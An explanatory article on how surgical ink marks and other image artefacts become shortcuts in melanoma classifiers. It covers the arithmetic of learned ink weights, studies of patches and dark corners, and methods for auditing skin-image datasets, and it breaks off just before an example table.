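# Ink and surgical skin markings as a shortcut in skin-lesion image classifiers

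## Ink marks, skin images and what a shortcut is

Melanoma is a cancer of the skin's pigment cells. A surgeon can usually cure it by cutting it out early, but it often kills once it has spread, so skin clinics put much of their effort into telling melanomas from nevi, the benign moles that most resemble them. Over the past decade, developers have built image classifiers that estimate from a photograph how likely a lesion is to be malignant. These classifiers learn from archives of clinic photographs, some of which show dots, lines and circles that doctors have drawn beside the lesion with a surgical pen, usually in the purple-blue dye gentian violet. A classifier trained on such pictures can learn to treat the ink itself as a sign of melanoma. The best-known demonstration is a Heidelberg experiment reported in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic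 Performance* (Winkler and colleagues, 2019), in which ink caused a device approved for the European market to raise more false alarms.

### Why doctors draw on the skin

Doctors mark a lesion with ink so that it can be found again. A patient with atypical mole syndrome can have more than 300 moles, according to *Tips and tricks in the dermoscopy of pigmented lesions*, and the doctor who picks out the suspicious one is often not the doctor who removes it. Weeks or months may pass between the biopsy, which takes tissue for the microscope, and the excision, which removes any remaining tumour, and the biopsy wound may heal in that time. *A Multistep Approach to Improving Biopsy Site Identification in Dermatology* (Alam, Lee and colleagues, 2014) cites a series of 333 surgical patients, 9% of whom could not identify their own biopsy site. It also cites a survey of 150 dermatologists in which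 surgery at the wrong site made up 19% of the "most serious errors" they reported. The ink has to stay visible after the surgeon disinfects the skin. Some clinics use blue or black permanent markers, so not every ink mark in a photograph is violet.

Ink can affect a classifier only if the clinician marks the skin before photographing it. Alam and colleagues asked a panel of skin surgeons about safety measures. For the consultation before surgery, 82% backed circling or otherwise marking the biopsy site, and 93% backed photographing the marked site for the medical record. The panel was considering lesions that another doctor had already biopsied, though, and a photograph taken at that stage may show little more than a scar. There is less written guidance for lesions that nobody has cut yet. *Tips and tricks* recommends photographing suspicious lesions before their removal so that the surgeon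 can mark and identify them, but it does not report how often clinicians mark lesions before photographing them. When they do, the doctor examines the skin, decides that one lesion needs to come off, marks it and photographs it, leaving the harmless-looking moles around it unmarked.

An ink mark records a clinician's suspicion, which can be wrong. *Photographic Confirmation of Biopsy Sites Saves Lives* (Jueng, Desai and Kohli, 2021) describes a 36-year-old veteran who came to a clinic in Orlando with six biopsy scars on his back, one of them from a melanoma. A nurse practitioner circled and photographed the scar believed to be from the melanoma. On the day of surgery, the surgeon compared the photograph with the pathology report and found that the biopsy at the circled site had shown no cancer.

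### From the lens to a melanoma score

Most images in this field are dermoscopic, meaning that they are magnified, evenly lit photographs taken through a dermatoscope. *Skin cancer detection using non-invasive techniques* describes the traditional instrument as a tenfold magnifier, a light and a transparent plate, with a film of liquid between plate and skin to suppress reflections. Newer instruments suppress reflections with polarised light and need not touch the skin. The choice of light changes what the picture shows. *Dermoscopy practice guidelines for use in telemedicine* (Deda, Goldberg and colleagues, 2022) advises polarised light for deep structures such as blood vessels and non-polarised light for those near the surface. A clinical image is an ordinary photograph taken without a dermatoscope.

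Both kinds of picture show more than the lesion. *Technique Standards for Skin Lesion Imaging* (Katragadda, Finnane and colleagues, 2017) lists 33 recommendations for skin photography agreed by an expert group of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a network of dermatologists and engineers. One is to centre the lesion and capture an equal area of healthy skin around it, which is where a pen mark sits. Another is to keep artefacts off the skin. From here on, "artefact" means anything in the image that is not the patient's skin or lesion, or that comes from taking the picture, such as ink, a ruler, a coloured patch or the dark corners that a round lens leaves in a rectangular frame. The group gave jewelry as its example and did not mention ink. Some artefacts are there as part of good practice, because the group also asked photographers to record the lesion's size, and one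 accepted method is to include a scale in the frame.

The classifier is usually a convolutional neural network. To the program, the photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. The network's first layer slides a set of small filters over this grid. Each filter is itself a little grid of numbers, called weights, and at every position the program multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The result is a new grid, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, which might be an edge or a patch of violet. The next layer applies filters to those grids, and so on, and the patterns that produce high values become larger and more complicated. At the end the program condenses everything into a list of numbers *h*, takes a weighted sum of the list and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

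*melanoma score* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. (A network that distinguishes several diagnoses uses a related formula that produces one score for each.) During training, the program compares its scores with the known diagnoses and adjusts all the weights, including those in the filters, to reduce the error. This procedure doesn't separate the lesion from the rest of the image unless developers add a step to do so, so a violet line two millimetres outside the mole enters the sum in the same way as the mole itself.

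A threshold turns a score into a decision. If the developer sets the threshold at 0.5, the program labels every lesion that scores above 0.5 as malignant and the rest as benign.

### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Suppose a classifier has judged 500 lesions whose diagnosis is known, with these (invented) results:

| | Program says malignant | Program says benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 90 | 10 | 100 |
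| Benign lesion | 60 | 340 | 400 |

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the program classifies as malignant, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of benign lesions that it classifies as benign, here 340 of 400, or 85%. The other 60 are false alarms. Lowering the threshold detects more melanomas but also produces more false alarms, so neither figure is very informative without the other.

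The third measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), doesn't use a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. The table gives 100 × 400 = 40,000 such pairs. If the melanoma has the higher score in 36,800 of them, the AUC is 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For scale, the review *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* reports that adding dermoscopy to ordinary visual examination raised sensitivity from 70.5% to 82.6% and AUC from 0.83 to 0.89.

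AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if ink raises every score without reordering them, the AUC does not change. At a fixed threshold, however, benign lesions that previously scored just below the threshold now score above it, and specificity drops. A team that checks only the AUC can miss a large increase in false alarms.

### The public image collections

Academic work on ink relies heavily on a few public datasets. The largest source is the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) Archive, an online repository to which hospitals contribute images. Since 2016, ISIC has drawn training and test sets from the archive for a series of public competitions, and papers refer to these sets by year. HAM10000, a collection that Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler published in 2018, supplied the training images for that year's lesion-diagnosis task and also became part of the 2019 training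 set, so results on the two sets are not independent.

| Collection | Source | Image type | Images | Basis of the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2020 | Six centres in New York, Barcelona, Vienna, Brisbane and Sydney | Dermoscopic | 33,126 | Pathology for every melanoma; mostly follow-up or expert agreement for benign lesions |
| HAM10000 | Medical University of Vienna; a skin cancer practice in Queensland | Dermoscopic | 10,015 | Pathology for just over half; follow-up, expert consensus or confocal microscopy for the rest |
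| PH2 | Pedro Hispano Hospital, Portugal | Dermoscopic | 200 | Dermatologists' assessment, with pathology for some lesions |
| Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) | Stanford clinics | Clinical | 656 | Pathology for every lesion |

The 2020 set shows most clearly how a doctor's decision gets into the data. It contains 584 melanomas, all confirmed by pathology reports, and 32,542 benign lesions, of which doctors had biopsied only 1,424 (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2020, *A Patient-Centric Dataset of Images and Metadata for Identifying Melanomas*). The other 31,118 were labelled benign without a biopsy, most often because the lesion had not turned malignant over at least six months of monitoring or because experts agreed it was benign.

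A lesion picked at random from the set has a 1.8% chance of being a melanoma, but among the 2,008 lesions that a doctor chose to biopsy, the share is 29%. If clinicians had inked exactly the lesions they meant to biopsy, a program that detected only ink could pick out lesions about sixteen times as likely as average to be melanomas. Real marking is much less regular, and Rotemberg and colleagues give no count of marked images. They excluded images with jewelry or tattoos, which might identify the patient, but they do not list surgical ink as a reason for exclusion.

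DDI, a dataset built to cover a wide range of skin tones, differs in that every lesion in it was biopsied. A mark that meant only that a lesion should be removed would therefore carry no information about the diagnosis, though doctors could still have marked the lesions that worried them most more often.

### Presence, association and reliance

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease, and that the model relies on. Ink fits the first half of that definition, since a pen stroke has no bearing on the cells underneath. Whether ink is a shortcut for a given classifier depends on three separate claims, which people often treat as one.

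*Ink is present in the data.* Anyone can check this by counting the marked images. Its presence alone is harmless. If a clinic marks every lesion before photographing it, all its images will contain ink, so the ink can't be used to tell which lesions are melanomas.

*Ink is correlated with the diagnosis.* Researchers can test this by comparing the share of marked images among melanomas with the share among benign lesions. If the gap is large, ink helps predict the diagnosis and a classifier trained on those images may learn to use it, but the gap alone doesn't prove that it did.

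"The model relies on ink" is a claim about the trained program. The direct way to test it is to add or remove the ink without altering the lesion and see whether the score changes.

Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, use a chest X-ray example to explain why a correlation between a feature and a model's output doesn't show that the model relies on that feature. In the example, a model detects pneumonia from cloudy areas in the lungs and ignores the small marker that a hospital puts in the corner of the film to tell left from right. A user tests it on films from a hospital where one style of marker happens to appear mostly on patients with pneumonia. The model's positive answers will correlate with the marker, so an audit that looks only at correlations will report the marker as important, even though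 adding or deleting it would change nothing. Someone could make the same mistake with ink after noticing that a classifier gives high scores to marked lesions, since those lesions may simply look worse.

The absence of an association between ink and malignancy in a hospital's images also does not show that a model ignores ink. A model that came to rely on ink in one archive keeps its weights when it moves to a hospital where marks are equally common on benign and malignant lesions. A model could also, in principle, react to ink without having seen a marked image in training. Dermatologists look for blue and gray, among other colours, in pigmented lesions, and a violet smear might activate filters that training had tuned to pigment. That would not strictly be a shortcut, but the patient with the marked mole would get the same false alarm.

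### False alarms and flattering test results

The more visible harm is to people with benign lesions. A doctor marks a mole, photographs it and asks the classifier for a second opinion, and the ink pushes the score over the threshold. In the Heidelberg experiment, specificity fell from 84.1% on unmarked lesions to 45.8% on the same lesions with ink. The patient may then have a biopsy that the unmarked picture would not have prompted. The doctor wanted an independent opinion, but the result reflects the suspicion that led him or her to mark the mole.

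The other harm is harder to see because it improves the program's measured results. In the table of 500 lesions, suppose that 50 of the 100 melanomas carry ink. The program catches all 50 because of the ink, and it catches 40 of the 50 without ink by the look of the lesion. The published sensitivity is 90%. If the marked melanomas are no easier to recognise than the others, the sensitivity based on the look of the lesion alone would be 80%. Specificity barely changes if few benign lesions carry ink. Four marked nevi, all wrongly called malignant, would lower it by one percentage point.

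A test set drawn from the same archive as the training images will not reveal this, because both contain the ink. The problem appears with pictures from a clinic that photographs lesions before marking them, or from a patient using a phone at home. Janizek and colleagues write that earlier medical image classifiers often degraded "to the point of being useless" at hospitals other than those where they were developed, and that researchers traced some of these failures to hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays. If a program relies on ink, the melanomas it misses would be those that no doctor has yet identified as suspicious.

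## How a classifier comes to read ink as a sign of melanoma

Before training, a classifier's last layer has arbitrary weights, and ink may move the score up, down or hardly at all. Training changes that by repeating one small calculation, and a single weight is enough to show how. Suppose that one number in the list *h* is 1 when the picture contains ink and 0 when it doesn't. (A real network spreads ink over many numbers, none of them so clean, but the arithmetic works the same way.)

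The program also needs a measure of how wrong its scores are. The usual one is cross-entropy loss. For an image with score *p* and label *y*, where *y* is 1 for a melanoma and 0 for a nevus, it is

*loss* = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

A melanoma that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30. For each weight, the program works out how much the total would rise if the weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a little in the opposite direction. This procedure is gradient descent. For the ink weight, the slope comes out very simply:

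*slope* = sum of (*p* − *y*) over all images with ink

Unmarked images have an ink number of 0, so the ink weight doesn't affect their scores and they add nothing to its gradient. A marked melanoma adds a negative number to the gradient, which raises the weight, and a marked nevus adds a positive number, which lowers it.

In an invented training set of 1,000 melanomas and 1,000 nevi, 30% of the melanomas and 5% of the nevi have ink. If every image starts with a score of 0.5, the 300 marked melanomas contribute −150 to the slope of the loss with respect to the ink weight, and the 50 marked nevi contribute +25. The slope is −125, so training raises the ink weight, whether or not the ink has anything to do with cancer. The weight keeps rising until the scores of the 350 marked images add up to 300, an average of 0.86.

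### How large the ink weight gets

The same invented figures also give the size of the weight, with one more assumption: within each class, ink is independent of how the lesion looks. Doctors marked 30% of the melanomas, say, without favouring the ugly ones. It helps to work in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is simply the weighted sum inside the score formula. By Bayes' rule, the evidence from the lesion and the evidence from the ink then add up:

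log-odds with ink = log-odds from the lesion + ln(0.30 / 0.05) = log-odds from the lesion + 1.79

log-odds without ink = log-odds from the lesion + ln(0.70 / 0.95) = log-odds from the lesion − 0.31

The distance between the two lines is 2.10, which is the ink weight that best fits the data. It equals the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, (0.30 / 0.70) / (0.05 / 0.95) = 8.1. The missing 0.31 goes into the constant *b*, which is the same for every image.

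| Invented lesion | Score from a model blind to ink | Score from the trained model, no ink | Score from the trained model, with ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Melanoma | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the nevus as melanoma if there is ink beside it, and misses the unmarked melanoma, which a model that ignored ink would have caught. The same weight causes both errors. The penalty for having no ink is small here only because most melanomas in the training set were also unmarked. If doctors had marked 90% of the melanomas and still 5% of the nevi, the absence of ink would subtract 2.25 from the log-odds, and an unmarked melanoma that should score 0.90 would score 0.49.

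The best weight for ink depends on the independence assumption. If doctors mark a lesion only for features that the camera also records, ink adds no information beyond the lesion's appearance, and its best weight is zero. If they mark it because the patient said it had been growing, ink adds information that the image of the lesion lacks. Most marking probably reflects both kinds of reason.

### Why violet on skin is easy to learn

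In ordinary skin, red is the highest of a pixel's three colour values and blue is the lowest. In violet ink, blue is higher than green. A single first-layer filter that subtracts green from blue therefore gives a high value on ink and a low one on bare skin, and later layers only need to pool its output over the image. Distinguishing the irregular pigment of a melanoma from the pigment of a nevus takes many filters over several layers.

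Experiments on toy images suggest that networks take up colour first. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on drawings of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on drawings in which the cues disagreed. All three types of network followed colour far more than any other cue, and two did no better than chance on the other cues. The third, a convolutional network like those common in dermatology, made some use of size and shape. The researchers attribute the preference for colour to the simplicity of a colour rule, because many more settings of a network's weights produce a simple rule than a complicated one. However, colour filled the whole object in these drawings, whereas a pen line covers a small area next to the lesion.

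*Availability* is how readily a network extracts a feature, as opposed to how well the feature predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) examined it with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The networks relied on the background more than an ideal statistical classifier would, given how well the background predicted the type of bird. If ink is similarly available, a real network would give it more weight than the 2.10 in the worked example. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) adds that availability rises with the correlation between shortcut and label, so more selective marking may make ink easier to learn as well as more predictive.

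Ink can also slow the learning of other features. The slope for any other weight in the last layer is a sum over images of (*p* − *y*) times the feature's value. A marked melanoma with a score of 0.5 enters that sum with a factor of −0.5. Once ink has raised its score to 0.9, the factor is −0.1, and the image has a fifth of its former influence on the weights for pigment and border. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term *gradient starvation* for this and gave an example using altered photographs of cats and dogs, where the network learned light intensity but not finer features such as whiskers. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proved, for a simplified network with two linked features, that strengthening the dominant feature reduces the response to the weaker one.

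It is less clear how much ink would hinder the learning of other features. In the 2018 account, frequent features starve rare ones, but 70% of the melanomas in the invented training set have no ink. Those 700 images keep their full influence on the weights for pigment and border.

Sharper pictures may not stop a classifier from relying on ink, even if they show enough of the lesion to determine every diagnosis. In that case, ink would add nothing and its best weight would be zero. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of case with artificial data in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each of 1,000 training examples was a list of 300 numbers. One number always matched the label. Another, ten times as large, matched it 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. A simple linear model reached 100% accuracy on the training data. When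 Puli and colleagues reversed the large number so that it matched the label only 10% of the time, accuracy fell below 40%, which is worse than chance.

The model had a perfect feature available but relied more on the larger, less accurate one. It fitted the 10% of exceptions by memorising their noise. In a skin archive, the exceptions would be the marked nevi, and a network could fit them using some accidental detail, such as a hair or a reflection, without reducing the weight it gives to ink. The researchers chose the factor of ten, and the corresponding factor for ink is unknown. But the result shows that a network may keep using a shortcut even when a better feature is available.

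### Why a test set from the same source looks fine

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort the rules a network might learn by how widely they work. Some rules work only on the training images. Shortcuts also work on new images from the same source, but fail when the circumstances change. A few rules still work after such a change. In the paper's example, a network learns to tell stars from moons using training pictures in which the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns the positions and does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it does no better than guessing when the researchers move the shapes around.

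A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so it could not have taken that shortcut. It can still learn to rely on ink, because a filter for violet responds to violet anywhere in the image.

In the invented archive, a test set drawn at random has ink on about 30% of the melanomas and 5% of the nevi, just like the training set, so the ink weight of 2.10 makes the scores more accurate. Even a program that detected only ink would reach an AUC of 0.625. Training on a million images marked at the same rates wouldn't remove the shortcut, because the odds ratio would be the same and the program would only estimate it more precisely. Geirhos and colleagues note more generally that shortcut opportunities rarely disappear as datasets grow.

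The fault appears when the model is used in a clinic with different marking practices. Suppose the new clinic marks every lesion before photographing it. All log-odds are then 1.79 higher than an ink-blind model would give. With the threshold still at 0.5, the model flags every lesion that the ink-blind model would score above 0.14, so it misses few melanomas but produces many more false alarms. If the clinic marks nothing, the model flags only lesions that the ink-blind model would score above 0.58, and it misses the melanomas between 0.50 and 0.58. In both clinics the lesions rank as they would under the ink-blind model, so the AUC loses only the boost that ink gave it at the original clinic.

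Pooling images from clinics that mark every lesion and clinics that mark none can create the shortcut, even though ink is uninformative within each clinic. For example, a referral clinic might mark all of its 1,000 lesions, half of them melanomas, while a screening clinic marks none of its 1,000, of which 20 are melanomas. In the combined set, ink appears on 96% of the melanomas and 34% of the nevi. Hospital markers on chest X-rays can work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia reasonably well by recognising the hospital, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

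### Coloured patches beside benign lesions

The arithmetic predicts that a network will use an artefact that is correlated with the diagnosis. Testing this on skin images requires a training set in which that correlation is known. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found one in the ISIC Archive. Of the 19,298 benign images they downloaded, 8,973 (46%) showed a coloured patch, an elliptical colour chart near the edge of the picture. None of the 2,506 malignant images did. Because the patch appeared only in benign images, every term in the slope for its weight has the same sign. The weight therefore has no balance point and moves further towards "benign" for as long as training continues.

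The study used VGG16, a standard convolutional network already trained on other photographs. It kept the network's filters unchanged and trained only the final layers on skin images. The filters must therefore have been able to distinguish a patch from skin before any training on lesions, and there is little reason to think that violet ink lines would be harder to distinguish.

They then pasted patches into malignant test images, keeping the 361 in which the patch did not cover the lesion, and removed patches from benign test images by inpainting, in which software fills a hole with plausible skin. They also trained a second network on images whose patches they had removed this way. They counted a lesion as malignant if its score was above 0.4.

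| Test images | Measure | Network trained with patches | Network trained with patches painted out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, unaltered | Sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Malignant, patch inserted | Sensitivity | 0.191 | 0.512 |
| Benign, with original patch | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Benign, patch painted out | Specificity | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| All benign images | Specificity | 0.750 | 0.775 |
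| Benign, never had a patch | Specificity | 0.537 | 0.586 |

Inserting a patch changed the network's classification from malignant to benign in 69.5% of the malignant images. (The paper describes this as a share of the cancers that the network had first classified correctly, but it equals the whole drop in sensitivity, so it must be a share of all 361.) To check whether the patches had merely covered something important, Nauta and colleagues filled the same areas with artificial skin instead. The large drops did not occur, so the patch itself was responsible.

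The table also shows how an ordinary test can hide the fault. Specificity was 0.750 on the full test set but 0.537 on the benign images without a patch. The patched images raised the average because the network classified almost all of them correctly. The shortcut explains only part of the gap between patched and unpatched images. With the patches painted out, specificity on the patched images was still 0.788, and the researchers suspect that patches tended to sit beside lesions that were easier to recognise as benign. Combining 0.788 and 0.537 in proportion to the archive gives a specificity of about 0.65 for the same images without patches, so the shortcut made the network's specificity look about ten percentage points higher than it was.

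More surprisingly, inserting a patch also caused the second network, which had seen no patches in training, to misclassify 33.5% of the malignant images. This network could not have learned to link patches with benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues think the unfamiliar object may have made its scores unreliable. If so, about half of the effect in the first network may have been unrelated to the training labels.

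A colour patch lowers the melanoma score, so its main danger is a missed cancer, whereas ink that goes with melanoma raises the score and mainly produces false alarms. The size of the patch effect doesn't carry over to ink, because the patches are large blocks of colour that never appear beside a malignant lesion, while ink appears on some benign lesions too, which gives its weight a balance point. The network learns both artefacts in the same way, since the slope has the same form for each, and training without either artefact doesn't make a network immune to it.

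### Dark corners in both classes

Dark corners make it easier to study a network trained without an artefact and one trained with it in both classes. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 5,512 images without dark corners, half of them melanomas, and tested them on 4,124 images that all had dark corners, also half of them melanomas. They trained one network on the unaltered images. For another, they added artificial black corners with a hard edge to the training images, and for a third they blurred the edge to make it look more realistic. Because the corners were added to melanomas and non-melanomas alike, they gave no clue to the label.

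The differences were greatest for large corners. These cover half the picture or more, according to *Revealing the Myths of Pre-Processing and Augmentation in Skin Images*, workshop slides by Yap, one of the researchers.

| Training images | Sensitivity, large corners | Specificity, large corners | AUC, large corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corners | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Hard-edged corners added | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
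| Blurred corners added | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The network trained without corners could not have learned to associate them with melanoma, yet it classified nearly every picture with a large corner as melanoma. The researchers point out that melanomas are often dark brown or black, so filters for dark pigment may have responded to the corners. When they painted out the corners in the same test pictures, specificity rose from 0.01 to 0.43 with one inpainting method and to 0.50 with another.

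An unfamiliar patch lowered the melanoma score and an unfamiliar dark corner raised it, so we cannot predict from these experiments whether unfamiliar ink would raise or lower it. If adding ink raises the score, the network may have learned to link ink with melanoma, or the ink may simply resemble pigment. The Heidelberg experiment tested a finished device, so it cannot by itself show which explanation is right. The repair depends on the cause. Balancing the marks between melanomas and nevi in the training data removes a learned link, while a network that reacts to ink because it is unfamiliar has to be trained on images that contain it.

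Large corners still shifted the decisions of the network trained with blurred artificial corners, now towards "benign", although Pewton and colleagues conclude that networks trained with artificial corners "learnt to ignore" them. That network detected only 39% of the melanomas in pictures with large corners. When the researchers painted the corners out, it detected 60% with one inpainting method and 49% with the other, while specificity fell from 0.80 to 0.58 and 0.70 respectively. Across the whole test set, training with blurred corners raised specificity from 0.23 to 0.49 and AUC from 0.61 to 0.66, but lowered sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.73. The heatmaps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect the output, also moved from the corners towards the lesion. They concentrated on the lesion even more in the network trained with hard-edged corners, but its specificity was only 0.13.

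The networks scored much higher during development. The one trained with blurred corners reached an AUC of 0.89 on validation images, which had the same artificial corners as the training images, but 0.66 on images with real corners of all sizes. The real images may have been harder in other ways. Pewton and colleagues also found faint patterns in real dark corners, apparently from light leaking out of the dermatoscope, that were missing from their artificial ones.

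Training a network on images where ink appears equally often on melanomas and nevi should weaken the link it learns between ink and melanoma, because the odds ratio falls to 1 and the best ink weight falls to zero. The dark-corner results suggest that marks drawn onto the training images would need the smears, gaps and faded edges of real pen on skin, and that only pictures of real ink can show whether the training worked.

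## Checking whether ink goes with diagnosis in the training images

To balance ink between melanomas and nevi, a developer has to know how often it appears on each. The ISIC images come with diagnoses, but researchers studying ink had to label it themselves. They usually start by labeling a sample by hand. A program then extends those labels to the rest of the collection, and someone checks its output for mistakes. The researchers can then tabulate ink against diagnosis for the whole collection and for each hospital, device and year.

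### Labelling a sample by hand

Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, went through 2,594 dermoscopic images from the 2018 ISIC competition and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They recorded which of seven artefacts appeared in each image: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches.

*The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) used broader categories to annotate 2,000 real and 4,000 synthetic images. Its "other" category included pen marks, gel bubbles, patches, printed dates, reflections and dust. Annotators agreed least on this category, so an auditor interested in ink should give it a category of its own.

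The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

*kappa* = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

Subtracting chance agreement matters because ink is rare in many collections. Two people who each label a random 2.3% of the images as containing ink will agree on about 95.5% of them, but their kappa will be about zero. The mean kappa across all categories in the study was above 0.70.

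A hand-labelled sample is often too small to show whether ink goes with diagnosis. If 2.3% of 2,594 images contain ink, about 60 images are marked. Suppose a fifth of the lesions are melanomas and ink has no link with diagnosis. The auditor would then expect about 12 marked melanomas and 48 marked benign lesions, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from roughly 0.5 to 1.9.

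### Extending the labels to the rest of the collection

The simplest program uses a colour rule. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, wrote a script that sorted 35,574 images from the 2017 and 2020 ISIC competitions into marked and unmarked folders by pixel colour. It worked fairly well for ink but missed some marks, so they picked the rest out of the unmarked folder by eye. It failed for rulers, probably because hairs have similar pixel values. Black permanent marker might also be confused with hair.

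Colour rules can also supply examples for training a network to find ink. In *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) applied three rules based on hue and intensity to 300 clinical images and chose the best outline of the ink in each image. They used those outlines to train a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, and counted an image as inked if the network found more than 100 pixels of ink. Their manual review suggested that the network matched a human on 95% of images, but they had no hand-drawn outlines to test it against.

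Bissoto, Valle and Avila used their hand labels to train a separate deep network for each artefact. The ink classifier reached an AUC of 0.978 on ISIC images but 0.757 on the Atlas, so an auditor who uses such a tool on a new collection needs to label a new sample from it. The three researchers later used these classifiers to label all 25,331 images in the ISIC 2019 training set. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) describes the same approach for about 20,600 images from that set.

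The last option needs no labelled images. It uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP turns pictures and words into lists of numbers, which are similar when the picture and the word belong together. In *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023) used CLIP to compare skin images with the word "marker". An image can match "marker" partly because it also matches general words such as "dark" or "coarse". They therefore predicted each image's match with "marker" from its matches with such words, and ranked the images by how far the actual match exceeded the prediction. The top images showed ink, but some may have ranked high because of ruler markings.

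MONET, by Kim, Gadgil and colleagues, is an image-text model trained on medical literature that can score skin images for named concepts in a similar way. It should know more dermatological terms than CLIP. Agarwal and colleagues preferred the more general CLIP, partly because heavy training on human-written text might mask predictive features that people do not use. Pen marks may be one of them, since people writing textbook captions have little reason to mention them. Both models only rank the images, so the auditor still has to choose a cut-off and look at the images on both sides of it.

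### How labelling errors change the answer

When ink is rare, even a good ink detector can flag more unmarked images than marked ones. Suppose a detector flags 90% of marked images and 5% of unmarked ones. In 10,000 images, of which 230 have ink, it would flag 207 marked images and about 488 unmarked ones.

If it makes these errors equally often on melanomas and nevi, they hide part of any real link. Say that 6% of melanomas and 2% of nevi have ink, an odds ratio of 3.1. The detector will report ink on 10.1% and 6.7%, an odds ratio of 1.6. An auditor who knows the error rates can undo the damage:

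*true share* = (*reported share* − *false-flag rate*) / (*detection rate* − *false-flag rate*)

For the melanomas this gives (0.101 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.06, the correct figure.

Errors that depend on the diagnosis can make ink appear linked to diagnosis when it isn't. Some melanomas contain blue and gray pigment, which a colour rule can mistake for ink. Suppose 2.3% of both melanomas and nevi have ink, and the rule flags all of these but also 3% of the unmarked melanomas and 1% of the unmarked nevi. It will flag 5.2% of all melanomas and 3.3% of all nevi. The odds ratio is again 1.6, although the true value is 1.

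The auditor therefore needs separate error rates for melanomas and nevi. The auditor can estimate these by drawing random images from the flagged and unflagged groups within each diagnosis and inspecting them by hand. False flags turn up quickly, but missed ink is harder to find because, with the 90% detector, only about one unflagged image in 400 contains any. It is more efficient to start with the unflagged images closest to the cut-off, or to look through all of them, as Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei did. They found that people could spot the marks quickly and accurately.

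### Almost no overall link in the ISIC Archive

Winkler and colleagues, who ran the Heidelberg experiment, counted ink in the ISIC Archive as it stood at the time:

| | With ink | Without ink | Total | Share with ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 52 | 2,117 | 2,169 | 2.4% |
| Nevus | 214 | 9,089 | 9,303 | 2.3% |

The odds ratio is (52 / 2,117) / (214 / 9,089), or about 1.04. As in the previous section, the best ink weight is the natural logarithm of this ratio, which is 0.04, compared with 2.10 in the invented archive.

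With only 52 marked melanomas, the odds ratio is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.42). Even the upper limit would give a weight of 0.35, which would raise a score of 0.40 to 0.49, far too little to explain the fall in specificity in the Heidelberg experiment.

Winkler and colleagues offered two explanations. The manufacturer had also trained the device on images that it did not disclose, and ink may have been more common on the melanomas among them. Alternatively, the network may have given weight to ink only in combination with certain features of the lesion. For example, if ink went with melanoma among lesions with irregular borders but with nevi among smooth ones, the two links could cancel in the overall table and the network could still use both. (A network can also react to ink that it never linked with any diagnosis, as the dark-corner experiments suggest.)

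The manufacturer could test the first explanation by counting how many melanomas and how many nevi in the undisclosed training images have ink on them. If ink is equally common on both, an imbalance cannot be the cause.

Outsiders could place the same mark beside many different lesions and measure the change in the network's log-odds. If the network learned a simple link between ink and diagnosis, the mark should add a similar amount each time. If ink affects the output only when a lesion has certain features, the change should be large for those lesions and close to zero for the rest.

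Another useful test would be to train a comparable network on the public archive alone and run it on the Heidelberg images. If ink strongly affected its output, that would show that a network can acquire the fault without the undisclosed images. To produce this fault deliberately, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei deleted the marked benign images from the ISIC data and duplicated each marked malignant one 20 times. Their network then did worse on the marked Heidelberg images than on the unmarked ones, so a strong imbalance is enough to produce the fault. It is still unknown whether the device's training images had such an imbalance.

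### Repeating the table by hospital, device and year

The Heidelberg count combines images from many hospitals. Pooling can create a link between ink and melanoma, as in the earlier example of two clinics. It can also hide one, as these invented figures show:

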